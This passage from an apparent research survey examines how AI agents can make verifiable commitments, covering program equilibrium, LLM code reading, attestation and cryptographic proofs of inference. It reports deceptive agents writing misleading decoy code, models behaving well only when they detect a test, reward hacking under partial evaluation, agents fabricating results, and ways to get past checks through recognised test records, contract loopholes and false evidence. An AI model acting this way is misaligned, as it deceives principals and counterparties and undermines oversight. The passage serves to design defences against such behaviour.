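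As in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of contracts, no new programs could enter to exploit the survivors. The result also assumes that each program sees exactly which program it is facing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do undetected, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game.

### Language models as readers of code

Most AI agents are not programs that another agent could read in this way. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which another agent cannot interpret, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. But a model can write a short program to act for it and show that program instead. In the labelling job, the buyer might submit a program that pays in advance only if the seller's program will order the careful procedure, and the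 seller might submit one that orders it only if the buyer's program pays. The buyer could then check that the careful procedure will run, but not that the labels will be correct.

An agent that can read another's code still has to understand it. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, and early attempts at practical analysis went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysis worked so poorly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

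Language models are much better at predicting what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the programs' names. When they also replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. All twelve models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

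Suppose a player cooperates when it judges its partner's program to be cooperative and defects otherwise, and its judgement is right with probability *a* for either kind of program. A program that cooperates earns an average of 3*a*, because it gets nothing when the player mistakes it for a defector. A program that defects earns 5(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting if the player judges correctly at least 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. At 88% accuracy, a cooperator would earn 2.64 and a defector 1.48.

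But the 88% accuracy is an average over programs that weren't written to fool a language model. A defector would look for code that the reader gets wrong, and accuracy on that code could be far lower. The test also covered only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, not the hard case where a program's choice depends on what it concludes about its reader.

### Models that write programs for each other

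Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, and differed only in their instructions. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever that helped, including through how their code looked. Selfish agents only had to maximise their score.

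In each of ten stages, an agent read its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. While running, the new program could also read the opponent's current code. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gains 1 point for taking either coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

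Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only kind that often used feints (programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead), but they did not earn substantially more than the agents they played against. Agents of every kind generally earned the most when paired with a cooperative agent. Cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two kinds, partly because they wrote many defences into their programs.

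One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move before choosing its own, and to hide this with a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The published program has neither the decoy nor the comments, and its look-ahead is plainly visible. The model wrote the plan and the program in separate steps, and it left the disguise out of the program. A more capable model might well implement the disguise.

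GPT-4o, which classified the programs, could read the agents' private plans as well as their code. A trading partner would see only the code, so it would probably miss some of the feints that GPT-4o identified.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, only selfish agents survived. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were each stable. The deceptive agents' survival doesn't necessarily mean that deception helped them, because the labels describe what the agents were instructed to do. Over the ten stages, the programs in this game became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, whatever the instructions.

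The experiment is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its design suggests. Programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. Both games already give players many chances to reward and punish each other, so much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play. A single-round game would have been a better test of what reading code adds.

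In a smaller test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that decide by looking for similarities with the opponent's code. The programs in each pair came from separate requests, with no chance to coordinate, but they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over twenty rounds. CliqueBot would cooperate much less often, since it defects against any text but its own. However, the prompt encouraged the programs to begin by cooperating, and it suggested crude clues that a defector could easily fake, such as how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear.

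Lin and colleagues have a model read the opponent's code, write a program in response, and revise that program based on its score and on tests of whether it runs. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents forage together on a grid. The results show that models can adapt to code they read. But because the players in these settings mostly want the same thing, the results provide little evidence about whether the method would work against an opponent that gains by cheating.

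### Strategies in plain language

Glass argues that if a program mainly asks a language model what the other program will do, the rest of its code adds little, so Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary English. In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally with the other player or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

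Glass wrote nine strategies, and each played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, won. Eight of the nine strategies shared with Mirror. The two unconditional strategies came last. Five strategies shared with the one that always shares, and only one shared with the one that always takes.

Two copies of Mirror face the same puzzle as two FairBots, because the rule "share if and only if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and both taking. FairBots need Löb's theorem to settle which happens, whereas Claude simply decided that the two copies of Mirror would share. A language model can also recognise a cooperative strategy however it is worded, but it can misread one too. Glass notes that strict rules sometimes misfired against cooperative opponents.

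Some strategies also judged how others treated third parties, which led to conflict between two that favoured cooperation. One refused to share with anyone who shared with takers, including the strategy that always shares. The other refused to share with anyone who would take from the always-sharing strategy, so the two took from each other.

The scoring favoured cooperation. Glass assumed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so a strategy gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. It could therefore share with five others to win over one more without losing overall. With a lower ratio, conditional sharing would have a smaller lead.

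Claude also applied every document exactly as it had read it. No player could publish Mirror's text and then keep the money, so these strategies were binding commitments even though they were written in ordinary English.

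## Whether the program shown is the program that acts

The programs in the last section were a few lines long, and each player knew that the code it read would choose its partner's action. A working AI agent is much harder to show, because its behaviour depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), the prompt, the contents of its memory, its tools, and the random draw that picks each next word. Suppose the seller in the labelling job publishes a short program that sends every record to a language model with the instruction "label this carefully". The buyer can read the whole program and still not know which model will answer, what else the prompt contains, or whether the seller will run the program at all.

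Running the program again doesn't always show whether it is the program that acted. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the results of ordinary model calculations change with the GPU software and how the computer groups requests, and that one different word changes everything after it. An honest seller may therefore be unable to reproduce its own labels exactly.

### What the other side can observe

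Duclaux and colleagues studied program games with partial transparency, where players see only part of each other's programs. Let Σ be the set of programs a player could submit. A transparency map τ turns each program π in Σ into a belief τ(π), which assigns a probability to each program in Σ. When one player submits π, the other player's program receives τ(π) instead of the code of π.

If τ(π) always puts all the probability on π, each program can condition on exactly which program it faces, as in the last section. If τ gives the same belief for every program, that belief carries no information about which program was chosen, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. Most real cases fall in between. For example, a buyer might be able to query the seller's model without seeing its weights, or might know only which company made it.

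In this model, each program receives a belief and has a caution level α. It cooperates if the belief gives a total probability of at least α to programs it would cooperate with. No program could exploit the original DupocBot, but a defector that looks enough like a cooperator can exploit this version.

For example, one map that Duclaux and colleagues use gives more probability to programs that behave like the real one. If each opponent against which a program acts differently from the real one cuts that program's probability by a factor of about 2.7, a DupocBot facing another DupocBot in their set of eight programs gives 77% probability to programs it would cooperate with. It therefore cooperates at a caution level of 0.7 and defects at 0.8. Facing a constant defector, it gives those programs only 4%.

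### Changes that nobody can see

Information about a program helps only if it is tied to what the program does. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, some other program looks the same to the other player and takes that action when it receives that belief. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which nobody picks a program at random) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

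To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. The first player can replace its program with one that looks the same but defects. The second player's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the first player gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only its action. Conversely, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take those actions are an equilibrium whatever the players can see.

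The theorem applies even when players reveal a lot. A seller might publish its model's name, its prompt and thousands of lines of code. If the seller can still switch from careful to careless labelling without changing any of these, publishing them gives the buyer no more reason to trust the seller.

Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If the buyer knows only how the seller's program handles a set of test records, the seller can behave well on those and do as it likes on all others. Tests can deter cheating only if the seller can't tell real records from test records. Developers face the same problem with AI models that recognise when they are being evaluated. In the labelling job, the buyer could mix records it has already labelled into the batch of 1,000 without marking them.

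Many changes to a program are noticed only some of the time. If the second player notices a switch to defection with probability *p* and defects in response, the switch yields 5 − 4*p* on average. Cooperating yields at least as much once *p* reaches one half. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 2 from defecting and a loss of 4 if the second player notices.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

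Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the eight programs could learn about each other, keeping the payoffs from their test of full transparency. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.5 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three. They tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, using signals based either on how programs behave or on the structure of their code.

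Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. Every simulated population reached it once programs that earned more could spread. Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

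These results support the view that more transparency makes cooperation easier, but the thresholds don't carry over to real agents. The eight programs are tiny, and nobody could add a ninth that looked cooperative and defected. Average uncertainty also doesn't show whether careless sellers look like careful ones, which is what matters most to the buyer. Two of the pairings depend on the unsolved logic question mentioned earlier. Under the other possible answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

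### Recognising a similar agent

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues proposed games in which an agent knows only how similar its partner is to itself. As Duclaux and colleagues describe them, each program receives one number measuring its similarity to the other and uses it to choose an action or the odds of each action. The agent doesn't have to understand its partner's code, which is useful when that code consists of billions of weights.

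Suppose both players submit the rule "cooperate if my partner looks like a copy of me". If each copy independently recognises the other 90% of the time, both earn 2.89 on average. A constant defector that passes for a copy with probability *b* earns 1 + 4*b* on average, which is less than 2.89 if *b* is below about 47%. But a near copy that differs only by defecting might also pass 90% of the time, and would then earn 4.6.

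A single similarity score doesn't show which differences between two programs matter. DupocBot and CupodBot differ in only three places in their code, yet DupocBot defects against CupodBot. An agent may also wrongly distrust a cooperative agent from another developer because it looks too different.

Shared weights are an especially weak sign of how another agent will act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's cooperative, deceptive and selfish agents all ran on one model, and the GPT-5.2 agents in Shi and colleagues' restaurant game went against nearly all the announcements they made to each other. An agent that learns it is dealing with the same model still needs to know what instructions the other agent's principal gave it.

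### Fixing a file and signing a promise

A hash commitment is the simplest tool for narrowing the gap between the program shown and the program that acts. The seller publishes the hash of its program before the job and shows the program later. Anyone can then recompute the hash. If it matches, the buyer knows that the seller has not swapped files since publishing it, because finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash does not show that the seller ran the file.

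Hash commitments can also keep something secret until it is needed. In the labelling job, the buyer could choose its 100 sample records in advance and publish a hash of the list. This hides the choice from the seller and prevents the buyer from changing it after seeing the labels. The buyer should add a long random string to the list before computing the hash. Otherwise, the seller could guess likely lists, such as every tenth record, and test whether their hashes match.

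Hiding a choice and then revealing it doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players could each publish a hash of "cooperate" or "defect", then reveal their choices together. Neither could change its choice after seeing the other's, but that was already true in the original game, so both would still defect.

A digital signature lets anyone with the seller's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this message. If the seller signs "I will run the program with this hash", it can't easily deny making the promise later. The signature doesn't show that the seller will keep the promise or which model wrote it, and anyone who steals the private key can sign as the seller. To prove a breach, the buyer still needs evidence of which program ran.

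### Hardware that reports what it runs

Attestation supplies some of that evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the operating system and the machine's owner are not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel, AMD and ARM all make versions. The process has three steps:

1. The hardware loads the program into the protected area and computes its hash.
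2. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has read.

*Conditional Recall* cites a 2024 study in which the protection slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs by at most 7%.

The attestation covers only what is inside the protected area. If the seller's program sends records to a model on another company's computers, the hash covers the instruction to send them but not the model that answers. The hash also doesn't cover prompts and memory that the agent loads later, unless the program records them. Any update changes the hash, so a buyer that accepts only one hash will, like CliqueBot, reject an updated program even if it behaves the same way.

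The seller could also run the attested program but do the job with a different one. To prevent this, the attested program can create a private key that never leaves the protected area and use it to sign each delivery. A payment contract could then accept only deliveries with that signature. The buyer would know that the delivered file came from the attested program, but not whether its labels were correct.

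The hardware can also fail. *Conditional Recall* notes that researchers have extracted secrets by watching a chip's timing, its pattern of memory use, and traces of instructions it starts early and then abandons. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A seller that runs its own hardware has physical access and a motive to cheat, so attestation is stronger when the machine belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the job.

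*Conditional Recall* proposes using the same hardware for promises to forget information. This would solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has the information and no longer needs to pay. If the buyer's agent inspects the information inside a protected environment and deletes it unless it pays, the seller can safely show everything.

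In the labelling job, the buyer's agent could test the labels inside the protected area, then either release the payment of 10 and keep the labels or refuse and lose them. The buyer could no longer keep the labels without paying. The scheme fails if a copy leaks out of the protected area. The decision also reveals a little, since a refusal suggests that the labels did badly. *Conditional Recall* uses game theory to analyse forgetting and does not measure how well it would work in practice.

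### Proving that a model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference, the running of a trained model, does not depend on trusting a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a case that such a proof would expose, in which a routing service secretly sends a request to a different model to save money. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything about the weights. The proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues ask for instead show that an action keeps a contract, but not how the agent arrived at that action.

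The checker can verify the result without repeating the whole calculation. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product *A* × *B* = *C*, the checker can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. This takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Real proof systems use more elaborate random tests and require the provider to commit to its intermediate results before it learns the tests.

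Zero-knowledge proofs of inference were impractical for large models in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and another that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

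By November 2026, two systems, FlashProve and Sable, had reduced the computing resources needed for provable inference to less than 100 times those needed for ordinary inference. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Solberg built Sable at MoonMath.ai.

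| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
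| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems ran on different GPUs and measured ordinary inference differently, so their overhead ratios are only roughly comparable. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents.

The systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, whose system is a rival, FlashProve by default checks only that one token is the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of a shorter reply. Sable covers the entire reply, including where it stops and the random numbers used to sample it. Those numbers depend on a value from the client, so a provider can't generate ten replies and send the one it likes best.

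Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. The proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time.

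The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound and hides the weights, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified.

### One proof may be enough

Suppose the careful procedure in the labelling job is to run an agreed large model on each of the 1,000 records, and the seller's whole cost of 6 is for computing. Each record then costs 0.006. At 50 times that cost, a proof for one record would cost 0.30 and proofs for all 1,000 would cost 300, while the job pays 10.

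But the buyer can ask for a single proof. The seller first publishes a hash of all its labels, and the buyer then picks one record at random. If the seller used a cheaper model on a share *x* of the records, it saved 4*x*, and the buyer catches it with probability *x*. A penalty *F* deters cheating if *x* × *F* ≥ 4*x*, so a penalty of 4 is enough however many records the seller cheated on. Withholding the price of 10 exceeds that. The seller must not be able to predict or influence the choice of record, and refusing to supply a proof must count as failing.

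Researchers have used the same idea inside a single run of a model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers. Its tests include the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though that result comes from only one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to every intermediate number by hashing, then reveal the numbers along a sampled path through the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The samples reveal some of the model's weights, and a provider that changed only a small part of the calculation might escape the check.

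If the buyer has its own copy of the model, it can use a check that takes less computation. In *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which the buyer compares with its own run. The fingerprint tolerates small differences between GPUs. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Such tests give weaker assurance than a proof that holds against any possible cheat.

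### What remains after a perfect proof

A proof that the agreed model produced a reply does not cover the rest of the agent. The seller's memory may have supplied a misleading prompt, a tool may have returned false data, or the seller may have ignored the model's answer and delivered something else. For example, the model might write "cooperate" while the software around it defects. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover that software too, or a gate would have to accept only the action the proven reply calls for.

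Proofs of inference are most useful in combination with tests. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible and commercially useful, because an auditor could confirm that the model in service is the one that outsiders evaluated. The provider then can't pass the evaluation with one model and serve another. But a single model can also behave well only when it detects a test, and the proof would still be valid because the model's weights never change.

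Random sampling adds a smaller problem. If an agent breaks a promise in one run out of 20, a buyer that tests it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no breach. The buyer needs 59 runs without a breach to be 95% confident that the breach rate is below one in 20, and that result applies only to situations like those tested.

### When the cryptography itself is in doubt

Signatures and attestation both assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. That assumption became less certain in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing its own unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a bug in one program would not remove them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the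 post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The statement doesn't name an affected algorithm, explain how practical an attack would be, or mention signatures. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three US agencies had said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat.

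We therefore don't know whether anyone could use these weaknesses to forge an agent's signature. If somebody could, they could make promises in the seller's name, and the seller could disown its real promises by calling them forgeries. Escrow would also be at risk, because signatures authorise payments on a blockchain. The Rupture Brief points out that the joint statement leaves open whether the weaknesses extend to the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Ordinary Ethereum accounts, which would hold the money for the labelling job under ERC-8183, use the same kind of signature. Attestation could be slower to repair, because some of its keys are built into chips.

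Tools that rely only on hashes are probably safer against quantum computers. FlashProve is one such tool, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its proofs to withstand quantum attacks. The joint statement doesn't mention hash functions, but one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from them, which is some reassurance.

Agents with long-running commitments can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. They can re-sign their open commitments with a post-quantum scheme while both sides still accept the old signatures. They can also put a hash of each signed record in a dated public log. If somebody later learns to forge the old signatures, a forged promise would have no log entry from before the forgeries became possible, and the agent that made a logged promise could not dismiss it as a recent forgery.

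## Where deception can go when the terms are checked

Each device described so far covers only some of a seller's conduct. A proof of inference, for example, can show that the agreed model labelled the records, but the seller may have given that model a careless prompt. A seller that wants to cheat can look for conduct that nobody checks. How much this matters depends on how much harm the seller can still do that way, so the displacement claim must be stated in a way that measurements could refute.

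### Two claims about total harm

Divide the harm that deception does to buyers into covered harm, which comes from conduct the check tests, and uncovered harm, which comes from everything else. Let *C*₀ and *U*₀ be the two amounts without the check, and *C*₁ and *U*₁ the amounts with it. The displacement rate is then

(*U*₁ − *U*₀) / (*C*₀ − *C*₁)

The displacement claim is that this rate is about 1, so total harm stays level as breaches of the checked terms fall. The rival claim is that the rate is well below 1, because the remaining ways to deceive are fewer, harder to use or easier to watch.

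Suppose that over 100 jobs, buyers lose 40 to careless labels and 20 to all other deception. A new test cuts the loss from careless labels to 10, but the loss from other deception rises to 35. The displacement rate is 15/30, or 0.5, and the total loss falls from 60 to 45. If the loss from other deception had risen to 50, the rate would have been 1, and the test would have been a waste of money. A rate above 1 would mean that the test increased the total loss.

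The calculation has to use losses, since a count of lies would treat a small exaggeration and a stolen customer list as equal. It should measure them per job, because a good check may persuade buyers to offer more jobs, and the extra trade alone could raise total losses.

Displacement also requires that closing one route make another more attractive. If a seller already labels records carelessly and sells copies of them, a test that catches the careless labels gives it no new reason to sell copies. Closing one route makes another more attractive when both are ways to get the same gain or when they draw on the same limited effort.

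The rival claim also has a weakness, because a way of deceiving the buyer can become more expensive for the seller without becoming less harmful to the buyer. If the seller can forge a test result at a cost of 1, it still comes out 3 ahead by being careless, and the labels are as bad as before. The extra cost protects the buyer only if it deters the seller.

### A format check and twenty hidden records

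Suppose the only test in the labelling contract is a program that confirms the file has 1,000 rows, each with a permitted label. Careless labels pass this test as often as careful ones. The deterrence condition depends on the difference between the two failure rates, which is zero, so no bond, however large, deters carelessness.

A strict format may even encourage agents to invent information. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on five types of task and found that they guessed, simulated results, concealed problems and sometimes fabricated documents. Strict output formats made this behavior considerably more frequent, probably because a format check rejects an empty field but accepts an invented value.

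The buyer can do much better by labelling 20 records itself and mixing them into the batch without identifying them. If careless work gets 30% of labels wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the test has a more than 99.9% chance of revealing at least one error.

Even a careful seller with a 2% error rate would get at least one of the 20 wrong a third of the time. The buyer can allow for this by failing only sellers with three or more errors. The test then catches 96.5% of careless work and fails 0.7% of careful work, so withholding the price of 10 is more than enough to deter carelessness.

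All of this depends on the seller not recognising the test records. It might recognise them if they come from a public collection or have appeared in an earlier batch. It can then label those 20 carefully and the other 980 carelessly. This costs 2.08 in total and earns the seller 7.92. The seller passes as often as a careful one would, so the test's power to detect carelessness falls back to zero, as we would expect from the theorem on undetectable deviations.

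A partial leak does less damage. If the seller recognises 10 of the 20 records, the test still catches about 66% of careless work, and withholding the price still deters it. New test records are cheap, since labelling 20 carefully costs 0.12 at the seller's rates. The rival claim is strongest in cases like this, where the buyer can renew a secret for less than the seller must spend to discover it.

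### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the classic economic argument for displacement. In one example, a factory worker is paid for each item. If the employer can count items but can't easily judge their quality, the worker may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer also finds a way to ensure quality, the worker may take less care of the machines.

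In the central version of their model, the worker's cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. Suppose the employer pays *a* for each unit of attention to a measured task and nothing for attention to an unmeasured one. Moving a unit from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker *a* at no extra cost, so any positive *a* draws attention away from the unmeasured task. When that task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if it has a good measure of the other task and the worker responds strongly to incentives.

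Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer restrict activities that compete with the job, or divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then give the first person strong incentives without causing the second person's tasks to be neglected.

A fixed fee wouldn't help in the labelling job, because the seller saves 4 by being careless however the buyer pays it. A fixed fee suits a worker who will do a reasonable job without being paid by results. Restricting how the seller works is more promising. If the seller must use attested software that runs only the careful procedure, it can't switch to a cheaper one. The buyer could also split the job, paying one agent by results for the easy records and giving the ambiguous ones to another agent under these restrictions.

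Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has a fixed amount of effort, that its work has several kinds of quality, and that the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives some weight to what its principal wants and some to the evaluation. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unevaluated kinds of quality than would be best for the principal.

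For example, suppose two kinds of quality matter equally, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The principal would want an even split. If the evaluation covers only one kind, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the principal's wishes, it spends 80% of its effort on the covered kind, and the total value of its work is about 5% lower than with an even split. If the evaluation gets 90% of the weight, the agent spends 99% of its effort on the covered kind, and the loss is about 23%.

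Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own evaluation. If one pair in ten interacts this way, 10 tools create at least 14.5 kinds of quality on average, and an evaluator that covers one kind per tool would cover at most 69% of them. With 100 tools, there are at least 595 kinds on average, and the evaluator would cover at most 17%. But the number of uncovered kinds is a poor measure of how much harm they allow. A test of the final result can cover many kinds at once, as the hidden records do, whatever tools the seller used.

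The theorem also doesn't establish the displacement claim, because it compares an agent under a check with an ideal agent, not with the same agent under no check. Without a check, the seller might neglect everything. The theorem assumes a fixed amount of effort, but a seller that buys more computing power to pass a test doesn't have to take it from anything else.

### Talk and terms before signing

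An agent can get around a check in at least six ways: mislead the other side before signing, use a gap in the terms that only it knows about, submit false evidence, deliver poor quality that nothing measures, exchange hidden messages with other agents, or take a new identity after a breach. The first two are possible before the check starts.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives an example of misleading talk from models trained to write sales pitches that win buyers. The description of one product didn't mention its material, and neither did the original model's pitch. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague and hard to disprove. After another, the model invented the claim that the product was made of silicone.

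In the labelling job, the seller might truthfully announce that its labels were 98% accurate on a public set of records, knowing that the buyer's records are much harder to label. A contract that penalised false announcements would not cover this one, because it is true. Comments in published code can mislead in the same way.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, show that penalties for false statements and penalties for misleading ones can have opposite effects. Suppose the seller knows the quality *q* that its labels would have on the buyer's records. A public benchmark gives a score *b*, which is *q* plus a random error. The seller makes a claim *r*, and the buyer then forms an estimate *P* of the quality. The seller's payoff is

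*P* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *b*)² − (*e*/2)(*P* − *q*)²

The seller wants a high estimate. It pays a penalty, scaled by *c*, for departing from its benchmark score, which is what a literal check can test. It pays another, scaled by *e*, for leaving the buyer with a wrong belief. If the quality and the benchmark's error both have a variance of 1, the model's equilibrium gives these results:

| Penalty for false claims, *c* | Penalty for misleading, *e* | Average exaggeration | Share of the buyer's uncertainty left |
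|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |

A heavy penalty for false claims leads the seller to repeat its benchmark score almost exactly, including the benchmark's errors. Its claims are more literally accurate, but the buyer learns less from them. If the heavy penalty is for misleading the buyer instead, the seller corrects for those errors and exaggerates more, but by a predictable amount that the buyer can subtract. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour strong penalties for misleading buyers, with some tolerance for literal inaccuracy.

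Machines are better suited to the opposite policy, since comparing a claim with a score is much easier than working out what a buyer believed. The model also assumes that buyers know how much sellers exaggerate. In the restaurant game, Llama-4-Maverick treated other diners' announcements as true, and a buyer that did the same with sellers' claims would benefit from a literal check.

The seller can also mislead the buyer through the contract. Contracts have unintended gaps because nobody can foresee everything, but a seller may propose a clause to exploit a gap it knows about. Suppose 300 of the buyer's records are long and the seller's cheap model handles long records badly. The seller offers a generous bond and suggests drawing the test sample from records of under 200 words, "to keep testing quick". If long records cost the same to label as the others, the seller can then label them carelessly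 and save 1.2. The checker will correctly report that the seller met the terms, so the seller won't forfeit the bond.

Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a clause can be formally consistent and still unexpectedly favour whoever proposed it, so each side should assess the final agreement as a whole. In this example, the buyer could ask which records can never appear in the sample, without needing to know anything about the seller's model.

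### Evidence and quality

A checker that relies on the seller's evidence gives the seller a reason to falsify it. *PCM* (2026) describes an agent that asks another to refund 120 dollars on an order. The first agent states that Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars for the order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular web address. The second agent can verify the signature on these claims, but that proves only who made them. The claims could be lies, or they could come from a hijacked agent or a failed tool call that the agent reported as a success. The oracles that smart contracts rely on have the same problem.

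The seller in the labelling job could sign a log stating that it ran the large model on every record. If the seller writes the log itself, a contract that releases payment based on the log still relies on the seller's word. Requiring a proof of inference for one randomly chosen record would guard against a false log.

Evidence can also mislead without being false. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that someone could write a hotel description to get a high rating from the language model chosen as judge, even if the hotel isn't good. They suggest testing the judge on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing, fixing what evidence it will receive, and limiting repeated attempts to get a better verdict. The paper doesn't test these measures.

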